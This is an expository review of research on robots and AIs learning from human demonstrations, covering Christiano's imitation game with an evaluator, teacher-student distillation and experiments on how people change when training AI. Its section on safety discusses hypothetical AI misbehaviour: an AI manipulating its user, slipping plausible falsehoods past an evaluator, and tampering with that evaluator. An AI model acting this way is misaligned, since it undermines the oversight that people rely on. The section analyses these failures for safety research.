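The proof has three steps. First, a teaching-aware robot is by definition the best response to a teaching human, so a literal robot cannot do better with that human. Second, the teaching human has adjusted to the literal robot, which the proof assumes never makes the result worse, so an ordinary human cannot do better with that robot. Third, the literal robot is the best response to an ordinary human, so a teaching-aware robot cannot do better with that human. Adjacent pairs in the list can tie.

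Milli and Dragan then tested this order on the paths that people took across colored tiles in Ho and colleagues' experiment. Each robot watched a path and picked the most likely of the eight sets of rules. As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot did slightly better than the teaching-aware one even with people who were showing the task. Although that difference was not significant, the teaching-aware robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did when a program based on the teaching model generated the paths.

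One reason is that people asked to show did not always teach. The model of ordinary performance was the better fit for 90% of the Do group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the Show group. When Milli and Dragan simulated demonstrators who followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

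This explains only part of the result, because even at 90% the teaching-aware robot would still have outperformed the literal one. People must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the researchers did not identify. A robot that assumed a mixture of teaching and ordinary performance predicted people's actions much better, but it was no better at inferring the rules.

A better model of people does not help, and Milli and Dragan prove that it can even hurt. Their example also works in a kitchen. Suppose a robot watches someone for nine mornings. On three mornings the person wants tea, and reaches first for the teapot twice and the kettle once. On the other six the person wants coffee, and reaches first for the kettle twice and the coffee grinder four times.

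Model A matches these frequencies exactly, with the person reaching for the kettle on a third of tea mornings and a third of coffee mornings. Model B wrongly predicts two thirds for coffee mornings. The person's actions are four times as probable under model A. But if the robot starts each morning treating tea and coffee as equally likely, then under model A they remain equally likely after the person reaches for the kettle. Under model B, the probability of coffee rises to two thirds, which matches the actual share of coffee mornings among the mornings when the person reached for the kettle.

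Model B does better here because its error offsets another error, the assumption that the person wants tea as often as coffee. With the right starting probabilities, model A would give the same answer. Wrong starting probabilities cannot explain what went wrong with the tiles, because everyone demonstrated all eight sets of rules equally often. But a robot in someone's home will often have to guess its starting probabilities, so it could make this mistake.

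### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan's theorem shows which mismatch gives the worst result, but a designer also needs to know how much each wrong assumption worsens the result. With an ordinary human, wrongly assuming teaching worsens it by the difference between the third and fourth combinations in the list. With a teaching human, wrongly assuming ordinary performance worsens it by the difference between the first and second. The theorem does not establish which difference is larger.

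In the two-goal grid, the average penalty rises by 1.54 when the learner wrongly assumes the person is teaching, and by 0.05 when it wrongly assumes the person is just doing the task. A simulation by Malik and colleagues gave the opposite result. The table shows how often the human and robot made the correct recipe out of four when the human sometimes made mistakes and the robot allowed for them.

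| | Literal robot | Teaching-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human only doing the task | 48% | 41% |
| Human teaching | 75% | 97% |

Here, the robot's success rate was 7 percentage points lower when it wrongly assumed the human was teaching, and 22 points lower when it wrongly assumed the human was just performing the task. The 22-point drop depends on the robot's other assumptions, however. A literal robot that expected no errors also succeeded 97% of the time with the teaching human, though only 38% of the time with the ordinary one. Success depended more on whether the human taught than on which robot they had.

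Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing four blocks. After two turns, one block stands on top of another. To finish a low shape, they must put both remaining blocks beside the stack. To finish a tall shape, they must put one block beside the stack and one on top, in either order.

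Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability b of only 0.25. The person puts a block beside the stack. Someone who wanted the low shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. The literal robot's probability for the low shape therefore rises to

2b / (1 + b) = 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one beside the stack, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, the person cannot get the robot to build the low shape. Assuming fewer errors does not help, because the calculation already assumes the person makes none.

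A teaching-aware robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have made that clear by putting their block on top, so it takes a block beside the stack as a request for the low shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in tasks where each goal has an action that can identify it in this way, more than one round of such reasoning would not improve the result. In that one round, the robot works out what an ordinary person would do, how a literal robot would respond, and what a person who foresaw that response would do.

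Lazarski and Fisac argue that this makes the robot more responsive even if its model of the person is wrong. It does, but the robot can make mistakes by responding to actions that were not signals. Suppose one person in four wants the low shape, as the robot assumes. The literal robot always builds the tall one and is right 75% of the time, whether or not people teach. The teaching-aware robot is always right with people who teach. With people who are only doing the task, it builds the wrong shape for half of those who want the tall one, so it is right 62.5% of the time. Wrongly assuming ordinary performance therefore lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for wrongly assuming teaching.

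A person who wants the tall shape can learn to put their block on top so that the teaching-aware robot builds it, but a person who wants the low shape has no similar way to get it from the literal robot. This is a good reason to prefer a teaching-aware robot when people work with it often enough to learn how it responds. It is a weaker reason when the robot learns from videos, because the people in them never see its mistakes. In longer tasks, the person may also have more chances to correct a literal robot.

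### People who know they are being taught

People face the same choice of interpretation when they watch one another. In the experiment where new participants judged the tile paths, the researchers told some of them that the demonstrator was teaching, whether or not this was true. Ho and colleagues first reported this experiment in 2018.

Believing that the demonstrator was teaching improved observers' accuracy much less than seeing a path from the Show group did. But the two had almost the same effect on confidence, raising it by 3.6 and 3.3 points respectively on a 100-point scale. Like the teaching-aware learner in the grid, people became surer when they assumed they were being taught, though the change was small.

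The researchers found no sign that this assumption hurt people when it was wrong. The effect of the information did not differ significantly between the two kinds of path (p = 0.52). People may give the demonstrator's intention only a little weight, as a teaching-aware learner would if it expected a low α. The benefit of the information was barely significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest harm.

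A robot could also try to work out whether it is being taught. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that estimated, from the demonstrator's path, the probability that the demonstrator meant to inform it. This estimate was higher for people in the Show group than for people in the Do group, and the observer learned more about the tiles from the Show group. An observer like this can treat a second wash as a message only when the rest of the cook's behavior looks like teaching.

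Milli and Dragan are less hopeful about this approach, since estimating how much each person was teaching did not make their robot more accurate. They suggest making robots easier to teach instead, perhaps by simplifying them so that people can predict what the robots will infer. Sena and Howard made this easier by showing participants on a screen where their robot would fail, and the robot did not have to estimate anyone's intentions.

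## A proposal to make the human perform tasks in ways the AI can copy

Seeing where a robot fails helps a teacher only if the robot could do what the teacher is showing it. In *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers what happens when it can't. He begins with a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, because a copycat would not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

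Christiano thinks some common objections have answers. People are never literally in the AI's situation, but they could operate the AI by remote control, which gives them the same choice of actions. If a task is too hard for a person, the AI could imitate a person who has another AI to help. The objection he considers serious is that machines can rarely do a complex task exactly as a person does it, even when they do other things much better.

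### When failing is the best imitation

In Christiano's example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, but in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

One standard measure of how far the robot's behavior is from the person's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

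divergence of robot from person = Σ R(x) × ln(R(x) / H(x))

R(x) is the probability that the robot produces outcome x, H(x) is the probability that the person does, and the sum runs over the outcomes that the robot produces. If the robot always fails, the sum has one term, ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the robot stacks the blocks slowly even once in a thousand trials, H(x) is zero for that outcome, because the person never produces it. The divergence is then infinite, so the robot minimizes it by failing every time.

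Two other measures that Christiano mentions also favor the robot that always fails over the one that always stacks slowly. The first is how often the robot does what the person does, which is 5% of trials for the robot that always fails and 0% for the slow one. The second is how accurately a judge can guess who performed a trial that is equally likely to come from the person or the robot. The judge can be right 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, and every time if it always stacks slowly.

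Behavioral cloning uses the opposite divergence, of the person from the robot, which weights each outcome by how often the person produces it. Because the robot can never stack quickly, this divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, so minimizing it does not favor slow success over failure. If the robot could stack quickly in at most 1% of trials, cloning would favor failure in the other 99%, since the recordings contain no slow stacks. In practice, cloning trains the robot to match individual movements, so it might instead attempt the fast stack and drop the blocks.

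If the person stacks slowly, the robot can match both the successes and the failures, so the divergence is zero. Even a partial change helps. By the first measure, the best imitator reproduces the outcomes it can, in the same relative proportions as the person, and the divergence is −ln of the share of the person's trials with those outcomes.

| Person stacks quickly | Person stacks slowly | Person fails | Best imitator succeeds | Divergence |
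|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 90% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0 |

A person who stacks slowly in just one trial in twenty gives the robot a way to succeed half the time.

Christiano points out that without this change, people want the robot to succeed slowly, which the person never does. The usual remedy is to have the robot maximize something, such as a reward function inferred from the demonstrations or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. Christiano calls this sensible and the only response researchers currently understand. But he wants to avoid some of the problems of maximization, so he looks for a way to fix imitation itself.

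### A guessing game for three players

Christiano's proposed fix in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, builds on generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Bengio and others had recently introduced. In that method, one neural network produces, say, pictures of faces, and a second guesses whether each picture is real. Each network improves by training against the other, while the real pictures stay the same. In Christiano's version, a person produces the real examples and changes them to make them easier for the AI to copy.

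The three players are the person, the AI and an evaluator, which is another AI. (The post names them Hugh, Arthur and Eva.) A round goes as follows:

1. The person performs the task and always succeeds. Among the ways of succeeding, the person looks for one that will make the evaluator guess "AI".
2. The AI makes its own attempt. Nobody tells it what the task is, and training rewards it only if the evaluator guesses "human".
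3. The evaluator receives the attempts and guesses who made each one. Training rewards it for guessing correctly.
4. All three adjust to one another, and the next round begins.

The game ends when one of the players is stuck. If the evaluator is stuck because it can no longer tell the person's attempts from the AI's, the AI has learned the task. Otherwise, either the person can't succeed at the task while passing as the AI, or the AI can't pass as the person.

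In the block-stacking example, the person at first stacks quickly, and the evaluator learns to attribute fast stacks to the person and everything else to the robot. The person finds this out and starts stacking slowly, which still succeeds but makes the evaluator attribute the stacks to the robot. When the evaluator trains again, it gets slow stacks from the person and collapsed piles from the robot, so it learns to attribute successful stacks to the person. The robot can pass that test by stacking slowly, and once it does, the evaluator can no longer tell the two apart.

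Playing a round for every action would take far too much human work, so Christiano suggests that the AI normally act alone, with occasional checks. In a check, the system stops before the AI's action takes effect. The person and the evaluator learn the situation but not the action. The person can ask the evaluator how it will judge, and then chooses an action that they want done and that is likely to pass as the AI's. The evaluator receives both actions and guesses which one is the AI's. It gains a point from the AI if it is right and loses one to the AI if it is wrong. The AI chooses every action as if a check would follow.

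### What both of them can do

The game can teach the AI anything in what Christiano calls the intersection of the person's abilities and the AI's. This intersection is narrower than the set of tasks that both can accomplish. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection contains no way of moving.

The exact definition depends on the evaluator, which divides the ways of doing a task into a set H that it attributes to the human and a set A that it attributes to the AI. The game is stuck if the human can't learn any of the ways in A and the AI can't learn any of the ways in H. The intersection can accomplish the task if the evaluator can't learn a division that leaves the game stuck.

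Suppose the task is to bring a mug to a table. The person can carry it by the handle or between both palms. The robot's fingers don't fit through the handle, but it can carry the mug between its two grippers or on a tray bolted to its arm. If the evaluator attributes two-handed carrying to the human, the robot can use it to pass as the human. If the evaluator attributes it to the AI, the person can use it to pass as the AI. The evaluator can't prevent both, so the robot can learn to carry the mug with two hands. If the robot had only the tray, the evaluator could attribute the tray to the AI and every other method to the human, and neither could pass as the other.

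Similarly, an evaluator that receives only a photograph of the mug on the table cannot tell these methods apart, so the robot could learn to do the task with its tray. A less perceptive evaluator therefore makes more tasks teachable, but it also misses more differences between the person and the AI.

### The star that only the person can reach

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares his game to a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. Their program also alternates between two steps. It finds a rule that separates the expert's behavior from every strategy the learner has tried, then trains the learner to satisfy it. The rule is a weighted sum of features, such as points scored, and serves as the learner's reward function. But the expert's demonstrations never change, and Abbeel and Ng assume the learner can do as well as the expert on any such sum.

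Christiano's example of what happens when the learner can't is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star that the AI is unable to reach. With some invented numbers, the method could go like this:

| Round | Person | AI's latest strategy | Weight on each 100 points | Weight on a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 points and a star | 100 points, no star | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 900 points and a star | 900 points, no star | 0 | 1 |
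| 3 | 900 points, no star | Few points, no star | None separates them | None separates them |

In the first round, the AI plays badly, and the rule that best separates it from the person puts most of the weight on points. The AI learns to score 900. The only remaining difference between it and the person is the star, so in the second round the rule puts all the weight on the star. Points no longer count, and the AI trains to reach a star it can't get. Its score may collapse even though it has just shown it can play as well as the person.

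Christiano proposes that the person examine the rule and stop collecting stars. In the third round, the person scores 900 without a star, as the AI did earlier. No rule can then separate the person from everything the AI has tried, so the AI can return to that strategy. The evaluator has to compare the person with the AI's old strategies as well as its latest one. Otherwise, the AI could alternate between two strategies, and the evaluator would always be trained against the one the AI had just abandoned.

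In this example, the person can read the two weights. The person would need more help with harder games, since the AI may move around the screen in ways a human hand can't reproduce. Christiano suggests the person could give an AI assistant instructions such as "move to this point" and let it control the character. The recording would then stay within the AI's abilities, as in teleoperation. Alternatively, a program could start from the person's path and search for a similar path that the evaluator judges to be the AI's.

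### Testing the safety claim

The claimed safety advantage is that only the person chooses actions for their results. The AI and the evaluator are each trained to succeed at a guessing game, and Christiano argues that this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. The evaluator adds some protection because a person would be very unlikely to do something catastrophic. An evaluator that can recognize a catastrophe will therefore attribute it to the AI, and training will steer the AI away from it. The developers can also block any action that the evaluator rates as probably the AI's.

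Unlike Cohen and Hutter's safety argument, which concerns AI that imitates people well, Christiano's proposal is meant for AI that can't. He notes that such an AI might still be good enough at other things to manipulate its user.

The protection depends on what the evaluator can recognize. One of Christiano's sample tasks is to write an explanatory document of a certain quality. The game does not discourage the AI from including a plausible falsehood that the evaluator cannot detect. Rare disasters are also a problem, even when they are easy to recognize. Suppose the AI does something no person would do in one attempt out of 10,000 and otherwise imitates perfectly. An evaluator that judges one attempt at a time can then be right at most 50.005% of the time, so ordinary training would do very little to correct the AI.

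The game also pressures the person to drop good habits that the AI can't copy. Suppose a robot can dig toast out of a toaster but can't unplug it first. Once the evaluator learns that unplugging the toaster is a sign of a human, the person has a reason to leave it plugged in. Christiano's rule that the person must always succeed guards against this only if the person counts safety as part of success. Someone who does will refuse to leave the toaster plugged in, so the game will stall and the robot won't learn the task, which is better than learning to do it dangerously. But a worker who is paid only for accepted videos might leave it plugged in anyway.

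An ordinary generative network does not plan to influence its evaluator, because training just adjusts its output in whatever direction would have fooled the evaluator better. But a more capable AI that planned ahead, even one that cared only about the evaluator's guess, could improve its results by tampering with the evaluator or by getting people to act in ways that are easy to copy. Christiano proposes having the AI consider only the current round, which reduces this risk, but training may not produce an AI that does so.

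To pass as the AI, the person has to know what the evaluator is looking for. Christiano lists three ways they could learn this. The evaluator could give detailed feedback so that the person learns by trial and error, the evaluator's model could be simple enough to inspect, or the evaluator could learn to explain its judgments. None of these is easy. Nearly half of the students in Huang and colleagues' experiment misunderstood a robot's glance at one of three bins, and the rule an evaluator uses to detect human writing could involve thousands of small differences in wording.

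Finally, the result can be less capable than either the person or the AI. A robot that can cross a room only by crawling gains nothing from a teacher who can only walk. If the AI can already imitate the person perfectly, the game adds nothing to ordinary imitation. The game is useful when the AI's way of doing the task differs from the person's usual way but is still possible for the person.

### Christiano's own doubts

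*Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* is more cautious than the original proposal. Christiano writes that hardly anyone seems to have studied how people might adjust to an AI's limitations. He says that the evaluator needs a new kind of transparency, and that it is hard to know without trying how difficult this will be to achieve. He also expects that in many cases the AI will only be able to do a task in ways that no person can imitate.

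Christiano calls his answer to this last problem bootstrapping. The AI imitates a person who has AI assistants, the improved AI becomes the next assistant, and the process repeats. With this help, a person might demonstrate techniques that no one could manage alone. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, however, he says he is less certain that bootstrapping would work here than in his related proposal to train AI on people's approval of its actions. He also warns that generative adversarial networks work well only when the two networks are roughly equal in ability, which might also be true of this game.

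Collecting the data would also be expensive. People have to give new demonstrations whenever the evaluator changes, so existing recordings are of little use. Christiano would not be surprised to spend thousands of dollars or hundreds of hours on data for an early project. He suggests starting with board games, puzzles or simple pixel art, where nobody has to act in real time.

Even so, Christiano suspects that researchers already do something similar without saying so. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he remarks that they focus on tasks that current systems can do, using methods those systems can imitate. Later projects fit this description. OpenAI limited the people who demonstrated web searches to the commands its model could use, and Microsoft told its robot operators to press buttons with the gripper closed. Engineers on those projects decided in advance what the machine could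 copy, whereas in Christiano's game this would be learned during training. He thinks that making the process explicit would help researchers see how it might break down with more capable AI.

### Machine teachers that adapt to their students

The closest implementation of this proposal uses a program instead of a person as the demonstrator. Robot engineers often train a "teacher" policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, giving it information that a real robot would not have, such as the exact position of every obstacle. They then train a "student" policy, which receives only camera images, to imitate the teacher. This is faster than having the student learn from images by trial and error, but it creates an observation mismatch whenever the teacher relies on something the camera does not show.

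Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, penalize the teacher for acting in ways the student cannot copy. The teacher maximizes the average of

task reward − λ × Σ T(a) × ln(T(a) / S(a))

where T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to action a in the current situation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The sum is the divergence of the teacher from the student. In the block-stacking example, the imitator had to reduce the divergence, whereas here the demonstrator does.

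In their first task, the program has to cross a grid with a maze in the middle, where a single path leads through lava. The teacher can tell path from lava, but the student cannot. If the path turns and the student gives a probability of one half to each of two directions, a teacher that always picks the right one has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. The researchers used a λ of 1.9 for this task, so the penalty for that step is about 1.3 points, while each new square of the path earns only 0.5. Walking around the maze earns nothing until the teacher reaches the goal, which is worth 10 points, but the student can copy every step.

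The adapting teacher learned to walk around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test. Teachers without the penalty went through the maze, and their students, including those trained with behavioral cloning and DAgger, could not follow that route. DAgger doesn't help because it only provides more of the teacher's answers, and those answers still depend on which squares are lava.

Training repeats three phases. First, the teacher practices the task with the penalty included. The program then updates the teacher's network, both to earn more reward and to bring its choices directly closer to the student's. Finally, the simulator produces images for a sample of situations, and the student trains to match the teacher on them. Producing images for every situation would be slow, so another network, the proxy student, learns to predict the student's actions from the teacher's information.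 The teacher, the student and the proxy share the last part of their networks, which turns internal features into actions.

The other two tasks were flying a simulated quadrotor drone past pillars and opening a drawer with a simulated robot arm. The table gives the students' success rates.

| Training method | Drone | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Shared network, teacher does not adapt | 38% | 61% |
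| Shared network, teacher adapts | 46% | 88% |

The teachers succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the students' failures came from the mismatch. With the drone, most of the improvement over cloning came from the shared network. Adapting the teacher added only eight percentage points, averaged over three training runs whose results varied by about as much. The 27-point gain with the drawer, over five runs, is more convincing.

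The teachers changed their behavior to suit a student that sees through a camera. Adaptation reduced the average angle between the drone's camera and its direction of flight from 63 degrees to 32. Without adaptation, the robot arm blocked the camera's view of the drawer handle. One adapting teacher learned to grip the handle from above, and another lowered part of the arm so that the handle stayed visible. These teachers learned to keep things in view because of the penalty, whereas the AgiBot team had to instruct its operators to make the robot look first.

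A further test on the drawer task suggests how much of this might carry over to people. When Messikommer and colleagues kept the penalty but stopped directly adjusting the teacher's choices to match the student's more closely, success fell from 88% to 47%, though the runs varied widely. When they removed the penalty but kept the direct adjustment, success fell to 74%. Engineers can give a person something like the penalty, for example by rejecting videos, but they can't adjust a person's brain to match a student's. Another difference is that the drawer teacher practiced for more than 98 million steps.

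The method lacks the safety advantage that Christiano claims for his game, because the teacher is a machine that optimizes for reward. It also has no evaluator that tries to distinguish the teacher from the student. It tests only whether a student does better when its teacher avoids what the student cannot copy.

### Penalizing the teacher or limiting what it knows

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested this method on four other tasks. They consider it the strongest of the earlier methods, but found that its teachers performed worse than ordinary ones. In QuarterCheetah, a simulated running task, the method lowered the teacher's score from 2,187 to 963. Its student scored 721, while the students of ordinary teachers scored below zero.

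Their own method restricts the teacher to information that the student also has, rather than penalizing the teacher. Two networks translate the teacher's and the student's observations into a common form, and training rewards them for giving matching results in the same situation and different results in different situations. The teacher acts only on the translated observation. The researchers prevent the teacher's reward from affecting the translation, because otherwise the translation would again include the teacher's private information.

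In a task called Corners, for example, the program starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach one of four corners, but only the teacher's original observation shows which one. An ordinary teacher goes straight there, so its student sees it set off in different directions for no visible reason. To check that the translation had removed information about the correct corner, the researchers trained another network to guess the corner from the translated observation. It was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as chance. A teacher using the translated observation therefore has to search the corners, which the student can copy.

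| Task | Behavioral cloning | DAgger | Penalized teacher | Restricted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 37% | 100% |
| TunnelVision (turning to look for obstacles) | 12% | 15% | 74% | 100% |
| CollectHealth (finding objects in a 3D room) | 28% | 84% | 49% | 98% |

The table shows the students' success rates. Among the earlier imitation methods, penalizing the teacher worked clearly best in TunnelVision and QuarterCheetah, but it was no better than DAgger in Corners and much worse in CollectHealth. The two groups also disagree about how carefully engineers have to choose λ. Messikommer and colleagues call their method robust because its success rate with the drawer stayed between 77% and 95% across four values of λ. Mammadov and colleagues call it sensitive and say the right value depends on the task. Both can be true, since Messikommer and colleagues used 1.9 for the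 maze and 0.05 for the drawer.

It is often simple to limit what a human demonstrator knows. The AgiBot team, for example, advises keeping operators from knowing where the block is. When the mismatch arises because the person knows something the robot doesn't, this is probably better than asking people to pass as a robot. It would not help in the blocks example, where both know everything relevant and the robot is just slower.

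### Teachers with extra information in language models

Developers have begun to apply the penalty to language models. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives hints taken from a stronger model's successful attempts, such as which tools that model used, while the student works without hints. As with the drone, the teacher's training objective is its reward minus a penalty for diverging from the student. On customer-service and travel-planning tasks, this worked better than the usual method of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that method had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. More detailed hints were not always more useful, because a hint can push the teacher's behavior too far from what the student would do.

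*PAST* (2026) proves that a teacher that hasn't adapted to its student can teach it nothing. Suppose a student has to write ten binary digits that are all the same. It starts by choosing each digit at random, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows which digit the student's attempt will end with and recommends that digit at every position. The teacher would always succeed by following its own advice. But the student doesn't know what its last digit will be, and 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever it has written so far. Averaged over many attempts, the advice is to write each digit half the time, which the student already does, so it learns nothing.

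A teacher that took into account what the student knows would recommend repeating the previous digit. The proof applies when the teacher comments on the student's own attempts, as in DAgger. If the student instead cloned strings the teacher had written, it would learn to repeat the first digit and succeed every time. So even a perfect demonstrator may need to adapt, depending on how the learner receives the demonstrations.

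### Whether anyone has tried it with people

Nobody appears to have tested Christiano's full game with human demonstrators. In the closest trial, Takahashi and colleagues told 15 people which of their movements a robot could follow. As in the game, a program judged whether the machine could reproduce what the person did, and the person changed their movements while still completing the task. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) describes an earlier version of the system, whose stated aim was to get people to give demonstrations that are easier for the robot to imitate.

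The large gains in that trial suggest that people can adjust their demonstrations to suit the AI when they get clear feedback. But the program that rated them was much simpler than Christiano's evaluator. It did not learn to tell people from robots, and it rated a given movement the same way in every demonstration. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment is less like the game because its standard came from a human. A light showed people whether they were matching another person's style.

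Even with a fixed standard, people had to work out their own corrections, because the feedback showed which parts of a movement the robot could not follow but not what to do instead. Takahashi and colleagues warn that people without special knowledge may need a lot of trial and error. In the circle task, people who felt only vibrations reported significantly more effort and frustration than the others, probably because they had to keep checking their speed as they moved. In Christiano's game, the evaluator would keep learning, so a correction that worked in one round might let it identify the person in the next.

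## How training a machine changes the people it copies

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act on different values, whereas someone who merely slows down so that a robot can follow usually still wants the same thing from the task. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, a standard experiment on fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as $10 with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who only wanted money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than 30% of the total.

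### Turning down money to train an AI

The 2024 paper covers five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from WashU, the researchers' university. Participants played as responders. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and told the others nothing about training. Across the experiments, people who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often.

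*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 213 people played 24 rounds each. The screen showed the proposer as an AI in half of the rounds and as another participant in the rest. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. Trainers also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". They knew that they would face this AI in a later session, but not how it would learn from their choices.

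Trainers rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 within-group standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

These trainers may have acted out of self-interest, because the later session paid a larger bonus. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told one group that only other participants would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a larger gap than in the first experiment. This time, trainers also accepted fewer of the $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair.

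Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, rejecting every unfair offer cost a person five cents on average compared with accepting them all. WashU's release mentions "a few bucks", far more than this payment rule allows. In the later session, the bonus rose to 15%. An AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would then be worth an extra 45 cents to the person who trained it, so rejecting unfair offers could be a good investment for people who expected to return. People who trained the AI for others would not get this benefit.

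The webcam picture is unlikely to be why trainers gave up money. It might have made them feel watched, and people often behave better when watched, but GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that trainers still gave up money in another experiment without the picture. Even so, a person who knows that an AI is learning from every choice may feel watched without a picture.

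The change also outlasted the training. Participants came back two or three days after a session of about five minutes, and the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Former trainers still rejected unfair offers as they had before. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit, but five minutes is a short time to form one. The trainers might also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or decided during the first session that an offer of $3 was insulting.

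### Teaching the AI or acting on principle

The title of the 2023 paper suggests that people were trying to make the AI fair. If so, they should lose interest in doing that when the AI's fairness cannot benefit anyone. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a version of the study in which no participant would ever encounter the trained AI, and the results were very similar. Participants may have imagined the AI being used elsewhere, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that the mention of training reminds people of their principles, which they then act on.

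Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes a game in which people would lose money by teaching an AI to be fair. The AI learned how to respond to offers by observing how participants responded to them. In a follow-up session, it would respond to proposals from the participants themselves or from others. An AI that accepts $1 out of $10 lets the proposer keep $9, so participants who wanted as much money as possible should have accepted every offer, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers. Across three experiments, they rejected unfair offers anyway.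 Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people train AI more by intuition than by calculation. But a person could also decide, after careful thought, that an AI should not let proposers get away with unfair splits.

Knowing that their data will train an AI is apparently not enough to change people's behavior. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) imitated the consent notices that privacy rules increasingly require. Some participants could choose whether their data would train an AI, and some could read about how the data would train it for future participants. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, long and short notices led to similar reading times and changes in behavior.

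People chose whether to read the notice, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, a company that collects data under such a notice gets a mixture of choices from readers and non-readers. Suppose that 20% of users read the notice and reject 60% of unfair offers, while the rest reject 40%. The data will show a 44% rejection rate, which matches neither group. A learner that receives only the choices cannot separate the groups, but the company could if it recorded who opened the notice.

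### How people act and how they want machines to act

Treiman and colleagues treat the trainers' choices as a distortion, since developers assume their data show how people normally act. On this view, the training data should contain *observed behavior*, what people do when no machine is learning from them. But the trainers may have given better data about *endorsed behavior*, what people would want a machine to do. Someone who accepts a $2 offer because they are tired and could use the money might still not want an AI to make such offers to others.

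Lauren Treiman, the lead researcher, gave GovTech an example of when the difference matters. People training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. But in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that always stopped could be more dangerous, because the driver behind might expect it to go. A car needs observed behavior to predict what other drivers will do. Endorsed behavior seems a better guide for its own driving, but only if the people who endorsed it had in mind the traffic the car will meet. Someone who stops at every yellow light because they are being recorded may not have thought about the driver behind them.

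The trainers' success would also depend on the AI they trained. Suppose an AI proposer chooses offers to maximize its own expected earnings. For each possible offer, it multiplies the amount it would keep by the probability that a person accepts. The acceptance rates in this table are invented.

| Offer to the person | Acceptance, ordinary play | AI's average earnings | Acceptance, while training | AI's average earnings |
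|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | $4.00 | 30% | $2.40 |
| $3 | 85% | $5.95 | 70% | $4.90 |
| $4 | 95% | $5.70 | 93% | $5.58 |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |

The AI would offer $3 if it were trained on ordinary play and $4 if it were trained on the altered choices, so the trainers would have succeeded in making a selfish AI more generous. People who later play with it in the ordinary way would earn an average of $3.80 per round instead of $2.55.

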